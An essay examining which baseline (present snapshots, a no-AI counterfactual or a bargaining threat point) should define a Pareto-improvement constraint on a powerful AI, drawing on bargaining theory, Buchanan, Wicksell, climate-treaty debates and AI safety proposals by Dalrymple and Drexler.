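# Which baseline should define a Pareto improvement for a powerful AI?

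## Why a rule against making anyone worse off needs a baseline

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. Economists use the idea, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, to compare outcomes. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting very powerful AI systems with a Pareto constraint, a rule that lets a system act only if nobody ends up worse off.

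A rule against making anyone worse off is incomplete until it specifies the outcome to compare against, called the baseline. The baseline could be people's situation today, their situation if nobody had built the system, or their situation if talks about its use collapsed and everyone did as much harm as they could. Bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties split the gains from an agreement, calls it the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The same action can pass under one baseline and fail under another. A more intelligent system does not solve this problem, because the choice of baseline is partly a judgment about who is owed what.

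### Improvement and efficiency

Two ideas are named after Pareto, and only one of them needs a baseline. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Evaluating outcomes* explains both with two farmers, Anil and Bala, who each choose between a mild form of pest control and a harsh pesticide. If both choose the mild form, each gets a payoff of 3. If both use the pesticide, each gets 2. If only one uses it, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1.

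Whether moving to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement depends on the starting point. Moving there from (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement, since both farmers gain. But if Anil starts with 4 and Bala with 1, the move is not a Pareto improvement, because Anil loses.

Pareto efficiency does not depend on a baseline. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, so checking this requires only the list of feasible alternatives. Three of the farmers' four outcomes are efficient: (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4).

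Efficiency can't replace a baseline as a safeguard, because an AI told only to reach some efficient outcome could comply by giving the whole world to one person. In CORE Econ's example, a very unequal distribution of food is Pareto efficient so long as somebody who enjoys it even a little eats all of it, because feeding the starving would mean taking food from that person. Nor does an efficient outcome have to be a Pareto improvement on an inefficient one. The outcome (4, 1) is efficient and (2, 2) is not, yet moving from (2, 2) to (4, 1) halves Bala's payoff.

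A safeguard against making anyone worse off has to use the idea of improvement, and improvement has to be measured from some starting point. In the textbook's usage, "better off" means that the person prefers the outcome, which need not mean more money. Each person therefore judges their own case, which matters once people disagree about what a good life is.

### The test, and the missing zero

The constraint fits on one line:

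$$P(d) = \{x : u_i(x) \ge d_i \text{ for every person } i\}$$

Here $x$ is an action available to the AI, together with its outcome, and $i$ ranges over all the people the rule protects. Person $i$'s utility under $x$, written $u_i(x)$, is how highly they rank that outcome on their own scale. The baseline puts person $i$ at $d_i$ on the same scale, and $d$ lists these values for everyone the rule protects. The permitted set $P(d)$ consists of every action that passes.

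Because the condition must hold for every person, an action fails if it leaves even one person below their baseline, however many others gain and however much. An action that gives everyone exactly their baseline passes, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, which also requires that at least one person end up strictly above their baseline. When an action's consequences are uncertain, $u_i(x)$ becomes an expected utility, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

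Standard utility theory doesn't supply the numbers $d_i$, because its scales have no natural zero where a life or a situation turns from good to bad. If they did, the rule could simply keep everyone above it. The theory usually rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which build a person's scale from their choices between gambles. Those choices determine the scale only up to a change from $u$ to $au + b$, where $a$ is any positive number and $b$ is any number. The zero is therefore arbitrary, as it is in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which both order temperatures correctly but don't place zero at the absence of heat.

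Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that in bargaining there is therefore no canonical way to decide which outcome counts as zero for an agent. This means the rule "keep everyone above zero" does not work on its own. Suppose someone's utilities for three outcomes are 3, 6 and 9. Subtracting 5 from each gives −2, 1 and 4, which represent the same preferences, including those between gambles. But the first outcome, which passed the rule on the original scale, now fails it.

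The trouble disappears if the baseline enters as an outcome and not as a number. Then any change of scale moves both sides of the test together, since $au_i(x) + b \ge ad_i + b$ holds exactly when $u_i(x) \ge d_i$ does. The cost is that somebody has to name the outcome. It may be a snapshot of the world, a forecast, or a lottery over several futures, but it has to come from outside the utility scales, because nothing inside them singles it out. (Critch's own candidate is the boundaries that already separate people, such as skins, homes and borders.)

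A rule against making anyone worse off requires only that each person end up at or above their own baseline. Applying it doesn't involve comparing one person's welfare with another's, which is a large part of why people find it attractive.

### Who has proposed it for AI, and why

David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who later ran a research programme at the British public research funder ARIA, listed thirteen problems in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). In the last, he argued that anyone who proposes "pivotal processes" has an ethical duty to make them "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Pivotal processes are, roughly, large undertakings with powerful AI that would end the period in which somebody could cause an AI catastrophe. He also gave a practical reason for the duty, which is that engineers and governments need to feel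 good about what they are working on and be able to cooperate without hiding their goals.

"As close as possible" makes a Pareto improvement an aim rather than a hard constraint, and allows that there may be no plan that harms nobody. Dalrymple also wanted the plan to be an improvement both by the citizens' own judgment and from a depersonalized view of well-being. That gives each person two scales, and he did not say which should take priority when they conflict. To choose the plan, he turned to bargaining theory, using as the baseline an equal chance for each person to dictate the outcome.

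Researchers still use the list. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field's research agendas by the problems on it.

Dalrymple uses several baselines in his own writing. The fifth problem on the same list includes a penalty for plans that push the world away from the "status quo", which he defined as the course of events in which no powerful AI systems take any actions. This baseline changes over time. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an earlier sketch of the design, has human reviewers compare a proposed policy with the "status-quo trajectory of the world" before deciding whether to deploy it. In the discussion underneath, one example of what a safety specification might contain is that everyone keep enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. That baseline is fixed separately for each person. These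 baselines serve different purposes in the design, so they don't contradict each other, but a person whose living standard is about to fall could be above one and below another.

ARIA's publicly funded £59 million programme included a £3.4 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which asked for, among other things, bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk. The revised plan by Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives as one example of a safety specification an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Ammann also writes that timely international consensus has become less likely on the programme's original scheme, in which powerful AI would reach the world only through verified "gatekeeper" systems. A Pareto constraint that covers all citizens would need agreement at least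 as broad.

The other well-known proposal is older and concerns human conflict. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a conference in London, asked what happens to that conflict if AI multiplies the resources available to everyone. His argument rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, that party has 1.35 and the other has 0.15, down from 0.5, which is a loss worth fighting over. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party again takes 90%, the other still has 100, which is two hundred times what it had.

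Drexler then supposes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. In the small expansion, a fair half adds about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), and grabbing 90% instead of half adds another 0.6, which is more than the whole fair gain. In the thousandfold expansion, the fair half adds about 6.9, and the grab still adds only 0.6 more. Given the risk that the grab starts a war, a reasonable share then becomes the better bet for everybody.

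Drexler's 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, uses the status quo as its baseline. Compared with the world as it now stands, nearly everybody should gain and hardly anybody should lose. He offers this as a way to align the goals of rival human actors, not as a rule about which actions an AI may take. Turning it into such a rule is hard because a footnote sets aside the deep disruptions of human affairs that he thinks come with any great technological capability. That omission is reasonable for his purpose, but a constraint on an AI would have to account for those disruptions, since somebody with two hundred times the resources, whose work and town no longer exist, might reasonably say they are worse off than they are now.

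Rules against making anyone worse off appeal to people who agree about little else. CORE Econ calls the judgment behind the Pareto criterion the least controversial one available. People don't have to agree on how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, because the rule forbids the loss. They also don't have to accept someone else's idea of the good life, because each person's fortunes count as that person sees them. In effect, each person holds a veto. Drexler wanted policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires would all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. He imagined eliminating poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires would build starships and the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft.

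Drexler told his audience that, given good enough productive capability, he was serious about this picture, in which everyone gains and the ranking of rich and poor stays the same. A reader who thinks the ranking unjust will notice that a rule that seems apolitical has protected it. People do agree on $P(d)$, but they haven't specified the baseline $d$, so two people can endorse the rule with quite different baselines in mind.

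### When doing nothing changes how people fare

Leaving the baseline unspecified hardly matters for a weak system. If the system does nothing, the world goes on as it would have without it, so "do nothing when in doubt" looks like a safe default. That default is not neutral for a capable system.

Software security is a current example. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. In one experiment she cites, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Methods for checking such code have not kept pace. Ammann expects this gap to result in useful applications that nobody adopts for lack of trust and in "security incidents we fail to prevent".

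Suppose an AI could find and repair the flaws in a hospital's software but stays idle. Attackers find the flaws first, the hospital loses access to its records for a week, and patients miss treatment. Whether the patients are worse off depends on the baseline. They are worse off than they were last month, and worse off than if the AI had repaired the software. They are no worse off than if nobody had built the AI, because the attack would have happened anyway. An idle thermostat in the same hospital doesn't raise this question, because nothing it could do would have helped. The more a system can do to change what happens to people, the more often the choice of baseline decides whether its idleness breaks the rule.

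### Three people, four options

In an invented example, three people, A, B and C, live with an AI that has four options, W, X, Y and Z, where Z is doing nothing. A is now at 10, B at 6 and C at 4, each on their own scale. If nobody had deployed the AI, A would have prospered, B's trade would have declined and C would have gained slightly, putting them at 12, 3 and 5. If the three fell out and each did what they could to hurt the others, A, the strongest, would end up at 9, and B and C at 1 each.

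The three candidate baselines are the status quo (10, 6, 4), the no-AI path (12, 3, 5) and the threat point (9, 1, 1). The threat point is a disagreement point set by what the parties could do to each other if talks fail.

| Option | A | B | C | Status quo (10, 6, 4) | No-AI path (12, 3, 5) | Threat point (9, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 11 | 9 | 7 | passes | fails (A) | passes |
| X | 13 | 4 | 6 | fails (B) | passes | passes |
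| Y | 14 | 2 | 2 | fails (B, C) | fails (B, C) | passes |
| Z (do nothing) | 12 | 3 | 5 | fails (B) | passes | passes |

The status quo baseline permits only W, and it forbids inaction because B would then fall from 6 to 3. The no-AI path permits X and Z. The threat point permits all four, including Y, which leaves B and C at 2 each, far below their current levels.

W is not a Pareto improvement on the no-AI path because A would get 11 under W and 12 without AI. B would go from 3 to 9 and C from 5 to 7, but the Pareto constraint does not weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Nor can we infer from these numbers that W triples B's welfare or that A's loss is small by comparison. Ratios are meaningless on a scale without a true zero, and one point on A's scale may be worth more or less than six on B's. Anyone who thinks W is obviously the right choice is relying on a comparison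 between people that the rule was designed to avoid.

W, X and Y are all efficient. Z, the outcome of inaction, is not, because X is better than Z for all three people. So efficiency rules out inaction but doesn't help choose among W, X and Y, which is what A, B and C would argue about.

A and B would disagree about which baseline to use. Under the status quo, B is guaranteed 9 and A has to settle for 11. Under the no-AI path, B gets at most 4 and A can get up to 13. A can get up to 14 under the threat point. Each has a respectable case. A can argue that A would have had 12 without the AI, so the AI's arrival should not leave A with less. B can argue that B has 6 now, and that an AI that could have kept B there but let B fall to 3 has failed B. The Pareto criterion does not settle which claim is better, and it cannot be applied until someone chooses between them.

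In the example, the no-AI path and inaction both give (12, 3, 5). I made them equal only to keep the table small. Once people rely on a system, switching it off may leave them in a quite different position than if they had never had it.

### What holds for any baseline

Raising anyone's baseline either shrinks the set of permitted actions or leaves it unchanged, because any action that gives a person at least the higher baseline also gives them at least the lower one. The threat point is below both other baselines for every person, so it permits every action that either of them permits, and more. The status quo and the no-AI path are not ordered in this way, since A's baseline is higher on one and B's is higher on the other. In the example, they have no permitted action in common.

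A cautious designer might want to satisfy both baselines, and so use the higher of the two levels for each person, (12, 6, 5). The system would then break the rule whatever it did, because W fails A and the other three options, including doing nothing, fail B.

The same logic applies to ordinary haggling. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) describes a seller, Aruna, who values her house at £50,000, and a buyer, Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. He then supposes that the market might pick up before they agree, in which case Aruna could sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000 and Mohan could buy elsewhere at a gain of £7,000. The acceptable prices then run only from £53,000 to £63,000, half the original range. If the two fallbacks were together worth more than £20,000, no price would suit both.

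*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives the AI version of that last case. In its formal model of exchange between humans and an AI, trade can keep humans above their baseline, $x_h$, only while the AI's independence, $\theta$, is below $1 - x_h$. Past that point, no split that the AI would accept reaches the baseline. The higher the baseline, the lower the level of independence at which a deal becomes impossible. This is a theorem about a model, not a measurement of any existing system, but it shows that a reasonable baseline can still be out of reach.

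The rule is sure to permit inaction only if nobody's baseline exceeds what inaction gives them. This matters because many safety plans treat inaction as something a system can always fall back on. Under the status quo, B's baseline is 6 and inaction gives B 3, so a rule to "harm nobody" requires the system to do W. If the system turned out to be incapable of W, none of its options would satisfy the rule. In such a case, the shutdown timer that Dalrymple wanted, which would stop the system after a fixed period so that people can change course, could force a violation. A designer who wants stopping to be always allowed has to keep every $d_i$ at or below what stopping delivers, or else exempt stopping from the rule and accept that B may fall below the baseline.

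Besides ruling actions out, the baseline has a less obvious effect on how people divide the gains from the actions that remain. In the house example, if Aruna and Mohan are equally patient, Muthoo expects them to split the £20,000 surplus evenly and settle on £60,000. Once their fallbacks are included, splitting the remaining surplus evenly gives a price of £58,000. Aruna gets £2,000 less, although what each of them would pay or accept for the house today hasn't changed, because Mohan has the better fallback and gains half the difference between the two. The standard formulas of bargaining theory, including the Nash bargaining solution, likewise measure each party's gain from the disagreement point.

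The same thing happens on the scale of a society. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a proposal for coalitions that bargain their way to mutual benefit, concedes that from trade "the rich get richer", with each party's gains typically in proportion to what it brought. Its defence is close to Drexler's: if growth is large enough and everybody shares in it, the inequality may be acceptable. Enormous growth does make the baseline's first job, setting a floor, easy, since nearly any division of a thousandfold expansion would leave everyone above nearly any floor (at least if resources are all that people care about). The baseline then matters almost entirely for its second job, shaping how the gains are divided. Drexler bets that people will care much less about their exact share once they are that rich. He makes an exception for those who value power over others, which abundance does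 not make less scarce.

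## The present state of the world as the baseline

Drexler compared the future with the present world, and most people understand "nobody should end up worse off" the same way, as worse off than now. A rule for an AI must also specify which moment counts as "now", because the world keeps changing while the system runs.

### Fixed, retaken and projected snapshots

A fixed snapshot records everyone's position on a starting date, and every later action must leave each person at least as well off as they were then. A retaken snapshot is updated just before each action, so the baseline is each person's position at that moment. A projected snapshot extends the trends of the starting date, so next year's baseline is the position each person was heading toward. In the earlier notation, person $i$'s baseline is $u_i(s_0)$, $u_i(s_t)$ or $u_i(\hat{s}_t)$ respectively, where $s_0$ is the state of the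 world on the starting date, $s_t$ is the state just before the action at time $t$, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the state that a forecast made on the starting date predicts for time $t$.

With perfect measurement, resetting the baseline before each action does not let small losses add up over time. If one action leaves nobody worse off than they were before it, and the next does the same, then nobody has lost over the two together. Losses add up only when the individual tests miss them, which can happen in practice for several reasons.

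If the snapshot of the present is retaken before each action, small losses can add up to a large one. Nobody can forecast exactly what an action will do to a person, so a workable test has to overlook losses below some size, say 0.25. For example, a translator might start at 10 on her own scale, and an AI might take twenty actions that each lower her by 0.2. With a retaken snapshot, all twenty pass and she ends up at 6. With a fixed snapshot, the first action passes because it leaves her at 9.8, but the second fails because it would leave her at 9.6, which is below 9.75.

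Bad luck has a similar effect. Suppose she starts at 10 and an action gives her an even chance of 12 or 8. The average is 10, so the action is allowed. If she ends up at 8, the new snapshot makes 8 her baseline, and a second even bet, between 10 and 6, is allowed too. A fixed snapshot rules out the second bet because its average of 8 is below 10. But it also rules out doing nothing, which leaves her at 8, so after an accident that nobody can repair, every option breaks the rule.

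Retaking the snapshot raises a person's floor after a gain and lowers it after a loss, so it is sometimes stricter than keeping the snapshot fixed. If a lucky year lifts the translator from 10 to 15, 15 becomes her floor, and an action that would leave her at 13 fails. The fixed snapshot allows that action because her floor is still 10.

The three versions differ most over losses that would happen anyway. Suppose demand for translation is shrinking whatever the AI does, and the translator is forecast to lose 1 a year for three years. The table adds other losses to that decline one at a time.

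| What has happened so far | Her position | Fixed floor | Retaken floor | Projected floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three years of expected decline | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Then ten AI actions, each costing her 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Then an illness nobody foresaw | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

By the last row, the fixed snapshot requires the AI to make up 6 points, including those she lost to the market and to illness, so the AI has to insure everyone against every loss. The retaken snapshot requires nothing, even for the 2 points she lost because of the AI. The projected snapshot requires 3 points, which is closer to what one might think the AI owes, but one of them is for the illness, which the AI didn't cause.

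Projecting trends forward also raises the baseline for some people. A shareholder who is at 10 and heading for 14 could block a plan that leaves him at 13, to protect a gain he has never had. How much he can block depends on the forecaster, who chooses how many past years to project from and which trends to treat as lasting.

### Why start from today

The present is the only baseline on this list that exists. People can compare an offer with what they have now and say yes or no, but they can't observe the world without AI or the world after talks have collapsed. Their consent can therefore test whether an offer is a Pareto improvement, at least when the baseline is a fixed snapshot and they are asked at the moment it is taken. According to the notes to *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021), by Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg, the economist James Buchanan thought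 that outside experts cannot know what would compensate someone for a loss. They can only guess, pay the compensation, and see whether the person agrees. A calculation that the winners could have compensated the losers doesn't count. By that standard, an AI's prediction that people would consent is only a guess, however good the AI is at predicting.

People also build their lives around the present. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) defined the status quo as the whole set of rules and institutions in force, including property rights and the powers of government. What each person holds can change under those rules, so a shop that loses customers to a better shop hasn't lost anything it was entitled to under the status quo. He cared more about predictability than stability, because people need to know what to expect in order to plan. An AI that followed his definition would let the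 translator's trade keep shrinking but could not abolish her pension without her agreement.

A further argument, from machine learning, is that the present state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have spent a long time arranging it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. She has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around would have left it intact, so the robot can conclude that she cares about it.

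The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice values each state of the room by a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of broken vases. It also assumes that she tends to choose actions that serve those values, though not perfectly. For any candidate list of weights $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every past that could have ended in the state the robot finds:

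$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It then searches for the weights that make the present state most probable, adjusting for how plausible those weights were beforehand. The robot acts on a mixture of these weights and its explicit instructions.

Shah and colleagues tried this in a handful of tiny simulated environments. The robot walked around the vase, and around a moving toy train that it would have broken by stepping on it. In another environment it received no instructions at all. It found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and went on picking them. In a fourth, one of two batteries was missing and the toy train was running, so the robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the remaining battery. (Agents that the team had penalized for changing things did not deliver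 it unless their instructions already rewarded a running train.)

These results support treating the present as evidence of what people want. They give less support to treating it as a floor, because in the apple and battery environments the right action was to change the state the robot found. Using the last battery counts as a loss if the baseline is the room's initial state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) similarly conclude in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that penalizing big changes to the world is a coarse stand-in for people's unstated wishes, because some changes are neutral or good.

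The method also failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken and the robot knew where she had started. Alice had never had occasion to break the vase, so the robot could infer almost nothing about her wishes from finding it intact, and it walked straight through the vase. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the pasts it considered would have taken her past it. This failure matters for a powerful AI because it could do many things that no human has ever been in a position to do, and the world's present condition may be little evidence of whether people would mind those things.

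Shah and colleagues' own example is oxygen. People want the atmosphere to contain it, but nobody put it there, so their algorithm wouldn't infer the preference. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) partly answer this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* by pointing out that people evolved on a planet with oxygen and came to need what was there. The present can therefore fit human wants even where no human arranged it. Their paper defines harm by comparison with how the world would go on from its present state if nobody deployed the agent, which is a projected baseline. They judge the severity of a harm against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to anything humans want. On that measure a broken vase is a small loss, and a catastrophe undoes much of what makes the present good for people.

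A second limitation is that the simulations contained only one human. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) restates the idea with a carpet so pristine that people must have avoided walking on it, from which the robot infers that it should stay off too. But when several people share a house, its state reflects the wishes of those who had the power to shape it. If the carpet is pristine because a master forbids his servants to step on it, the robot would be right about what the master wants but would overlook the servants, who have to walk around it.

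### Buchanan and "we start from here"

"We start from here," Buchanan wrote in his best-known argument for using the status quo as the baseline, "and not from someplace else." The chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* explains that people can imagine any number of better arrangements, but only one set of rules exists, and every proposal is a proposal to change it. Buchanan did not claim that the status quo was good, and he denied that he was defending it. He wanted to know which changes everybody could agree to.

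He thought such agreement could redistribute a good deal, and he gave a numerical example. Without any rules, two people, A and B, would end up with 10 and 2 units after what they spend on fighting and defence. They agree to disarm, which saves each of them 5, so they have 15 and 7. Years later A comes to believe that B has grown stronger and that a return to fighting would now give each of them 6. A may then offer to move to 13 and 9. This is not a Pareto improvement over a fixed snapshot of their holdings, because A loses 2, but it can be a gain for A compared with what he expects under the old terms. If A cares only about his average outcome and thinks the chance of a collapse is $p$, the old terms are worth $15 - 9p$ to him, so a safe 13 is better once $p$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22%.

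So Buchanan's way of starting from here relies on a forecast, which includes what each party could get by fighting. It also relies on A being worried about keeping A's share. In a version with more people, a state protects everyone's share, and Buchanan notes that A will not voluntarily give anything up as long as A trusts the state to keep doing so. A powerful AI that reliably held everyone at or above a fixed snapshot would remove the insecurity that, in Buchanan's account, leads people with large shares to bargain. His argument therefore gives much weaker support to a floor that nobody can break than to one enforced by fallible police.

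The fact that change starts from the present also doesn't imply that it must leave nobody worse off than they are now. To reach that rule, Buchanan added the premise that there is no standard for judging institutions apart from people's agreement. Munger and Vanberg trace his attachment to the status quo to this scepticism about other standards, and the main dispute about this baseline is whether the scepticism is justified.

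### Whose veto, and over what

Critics of unanimity say that it favours the status quo. It treats the alternatives unequally, because the present arrangement survives unless everybody rejects it. It also treats people unequally, because those who like the present arrangement can impose it on everyone else. The same problem affects any rule that requires more than a simple majority. Munger and Vanberg illustrate it with five voters and a two-thirds rule. If three want a change and two don't, the status quo stays, and it still stays if all five reverse their preferences. In a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2013), the economist Peter Boettke asked what follows if the status quo is already biased towards one group and the proposed reforms aim to upset it. Under a Pareto constraint, the favoured group can block those reforms.

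Munger and Vanberg grant that this is a serious challenge, but they reply that anyone who wants to override the veto needs a standard for deciding which arrangements are legitimate, and that standard has to come from somewhere. Buchanan asked more sharply, "who are you and I to impose our private values". The question applies with some force to the few engineers who would build a theory of just property into a very powerful AI.

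The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose work Buchanan built on, thought a unanimity rule needed such a baseline. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell 1958), the English version of an 1896 essay, he proposed that parliament vote on each public service together with a particular way of sharing its cost, and adopt it only if everybody, or nearly everybody, approves. Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 20 to three people. Taxes of 45, 30 and 15 would leave all three better off. Any project worth more than it costs has a division like this, and Wicksell took the failure to find one as proof that the project was not worth having.

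Wicksell added the condition that taxation can be just only if the existing distribution of property and income is just. Where it isn't, he thought society had the right and the duty to revise it, and he saw no point in waiting for the current owners to agree. He applied this view in his politics. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, reports that he favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes to level people's opportunities and counted obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice.

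*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) describes how Buchanan and the economist Richard Musgrave both based their approaches to public finance on Wicksell's essay. Buchanan made unanimity the centre of his theory, while Musgrave gave government a separate job of correcting the distribution. A Pareto constraint measured from today's holdings adopts Wicksell's voting rule without his condition that the existing distribution be just. Adding that condition would mean correcting the distribution first, which would leave some people with less than they hold today.

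If everyone's position on a single date, such as 1 January, becomes their permanent floor, and people know this in advance, they can seize something on 31 December and keep it. Anyone born after the baseline date has no recorded position, so a designer would have to invent a floor for them or leave them unprotected.

### A treaty that pays the polluter

The same debate has already taken place in climate policy, about states rather than individuals. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach defended what they called International Paretianism, the principle that a climate treaty should leave every state better off by that state's own judgment. Their baseline is a projected one, because they compare each state's position under the treaty with what it could expect without one.

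In a hypothetical case, a rich country has an income of 100 and a low-lying country has 60. If nothing changes, the rich country's emissions will cause floods that reduce the low-lying country's income to 40. A treaty that prevents most of the flooding would cost the rich country 5 in emission cuts, leaving the two countries with 95 and 55. This is not a Pareto improvement over the projected outcome, because the rich country would have less than 100. The treaty becomes a Pareto improvement if the low-lying country pays the rich country between 5 and 15. With a payment of 8, for example, they end up with 103 and 47.

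The country facing the floods has to pay the country causing them. Posner and Weisbach acknowledged that such a treaty might require payments to rich states, possibly even from poor and vulnerable ones such as Bangladesh. Using a fixed snapshot of today's incomes as the baseline doesn't help, because the two countries now have 160 between them and the treaty leaves only 150 to divide, so no division would leave both at least as well off as they are today.

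The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, a persistent critic of the principle, compares the result to extortion. The rich country's high baseline and the poor country's low one both come from emissions that the rich country had no right to impose, yet the principle treats them as neutral. He also objects to letting states judge their own interests, because governments speak mainly for people alive now, while much of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born and have no one to represent them.

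Posner and Weisbach reply that they offered the principle as a description of what is feasible, not as an account of justice. States don't sign treaties they expect to lose from, or don't comply if they do sign. A just treaty that nobody joins does nothing to prevent floods, and the poorest countries have the most to lose from delay. On this view, rich countries may well owe poor ones a great deal, but a climate treaty is a bad way to collect the debt, and making repayment a condition of the treaty puts both the treaty and the repayment at risk.

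The reply is strong where each party can walk away. Whether it holds for AI depends on when people apply the rule. Before anyone deploys a powerful system, governments and companies can refuse to cooperate, and they may never agree to a plan that threatens what they now have. Dalrymple's practical case for Pareto improvements relies on a similar argument. Once a system is powerful enough to act without anyone's cooperation, the feasibility argument no longer applies, and anyone defending today's holdings as the floor has to explain why those holdings deserve protection.

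### What people treat as theirs

Many people feel entitled to existing terms, whether or not a philosophical argument supports them. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), reported telephone surveys of residents of Toronto and Vancouver. In one question, a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair.

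Another pair of questions concerned a photocopying shop that had paid its one employee $9 an hour for six months. Unemployment then rose, and similar shops began hiring reliable workers at $7. When the owner cut the employee's pay to $7, 83% of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, 73% found it acceptable. The job and the market wage were the same in both cases, but only the first worker had already been earning $9.

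This counts in favour of the status quo baseline, because an AI that respected existing terms would respect something many people care about. But the entitlements in the surveys don't closely match any of the three snapshots. When a grocer's wholesale cost for lettuce rose by 30 cents a head, 79% of respondents thought it acceptable to charge customers 30 cents more. People evidently thought the grocer could protect his usual profit by passing on a loss that came from elsewhere, even though his customers then paid more than before.

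Respondents also seem to have judged pay by its dollar amount rather than its buying power. When a company making a small profit cut wages by 7% in a recession without inflation, 62% called it unfair. When inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by only 5%, 78% found it acceptable, although workers lost about as much buying power. A baseline that measured only current living standards would treat the two cases alike.

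Later work found a similar dislike of price rises outside Canada. For *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets* (1991), Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York whether it is fair for flower sellers to raise prices on a holiday, when demand is high. About two-thirds in each city said no. Their question did not test whether existing employees have a stronger claim than new ones, so it supports only part of the 1986 findings.

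Kahneman and his co-authors wrote that people judge fairness by existing terms because those terms are normal, not necessarily because they are just. Terms that people at first resent can become the standard if they last long enough. If that is right, the sense of entitlement that makes a snapshot feel fair would develop under almost any arrangement, including one that began with a theft.

An AI that takes the present as its baseline treats current holdings as needing no justification. It gives the same protection to someone who built a business and someone who acquired one through undiscovered fraud, and the fraud victim's baseline already includes the loss. Buchanan could say that he was only describing where reform has to begin, but a designer who makes this baseline binding also decides that the victim can recover the business only if the new owner agrees or receives enough to be no worse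 off.

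## The world without the AI as the baseline

Under the no-AI counterfactual, each person's baseline is the position they would have reached if the AI had not existed or nobody had deployed it. The AI then has to make up for only the losses it causes. Courts use a similar test when they set damages, asking where the claimant would be if the wrong had not happened.

This baseline gives a more sensible result for the translator than any of the snapshots did. She started at 10, lost 3 to a shrinking market, 2 to the AI's actions and 1 to an illness, and ended at 4. Without the AI she would still have lost 4 to the market and the illness, so her baseline is 6. The AI has to make up 2 points, the amount she lost to its actions. The fixed, projected and retaken snapshots required it to make up 6, 3 and 0 points.

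That calculation was easy because the example had only one AI. When several developers are building similar systems, "without the AI" can mean quite different worlds.

### Three worlds without it

The world without the AI could be one where a developer withholds a particular system and releases a successor later, one where nobody builds a system of that power, or one where this developer leaves the field while its rivals continue.

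Dalrymple chose the world in which nobody builds one. He has explained that the winner of his dictator lottery would pick only among Pareto improvements on "no superintelligence", a superintelligence being an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (A critic replied that if even two people were sufficiently determined to see others punished, this baseline might permit nothing at all.)

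In an invented example, a system takes over most translation work, finds a treatment that a patient needs within the year, and has a security flaw that costs a bank customer some savings. The top row of numbers gives each person's position if the developer deploys the system. The other rows give the three possible baselines.

| | Translator | Patient | Bank customer | Worse off because of the system |
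|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys the system | 5 | 9 | 6 | |
| The developer releases a safer successor a year later instead | 5 | 4 | 7 | Bank customer |
| Nobody builds a system of this power | 8 | 4 | 7 | Translator and bank customer |
| The developer abstains and a careless rival goes on | 5 | 7 | 3 | Nobody |

Comparing the system with the safer successor counts the harm from the system's own faults, but not the harm that AI in general does to translators. Comparing it with a world where nobody builds such a system counts both. If a careless rival would have been deployed instead, the deployment is a Pareto improvement, so the translator and the bank customer have no complaint under the rule.

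A developer has an understandable reason to prefer the last comparison. If the baseline is "nobody builds one" but a rival is going ahead, the developer breaks the rule even by abstaining, because the translator ends up at 5 when her baseline is 8. The developer can fairly object that it has no way to ensure that nobody builds one.

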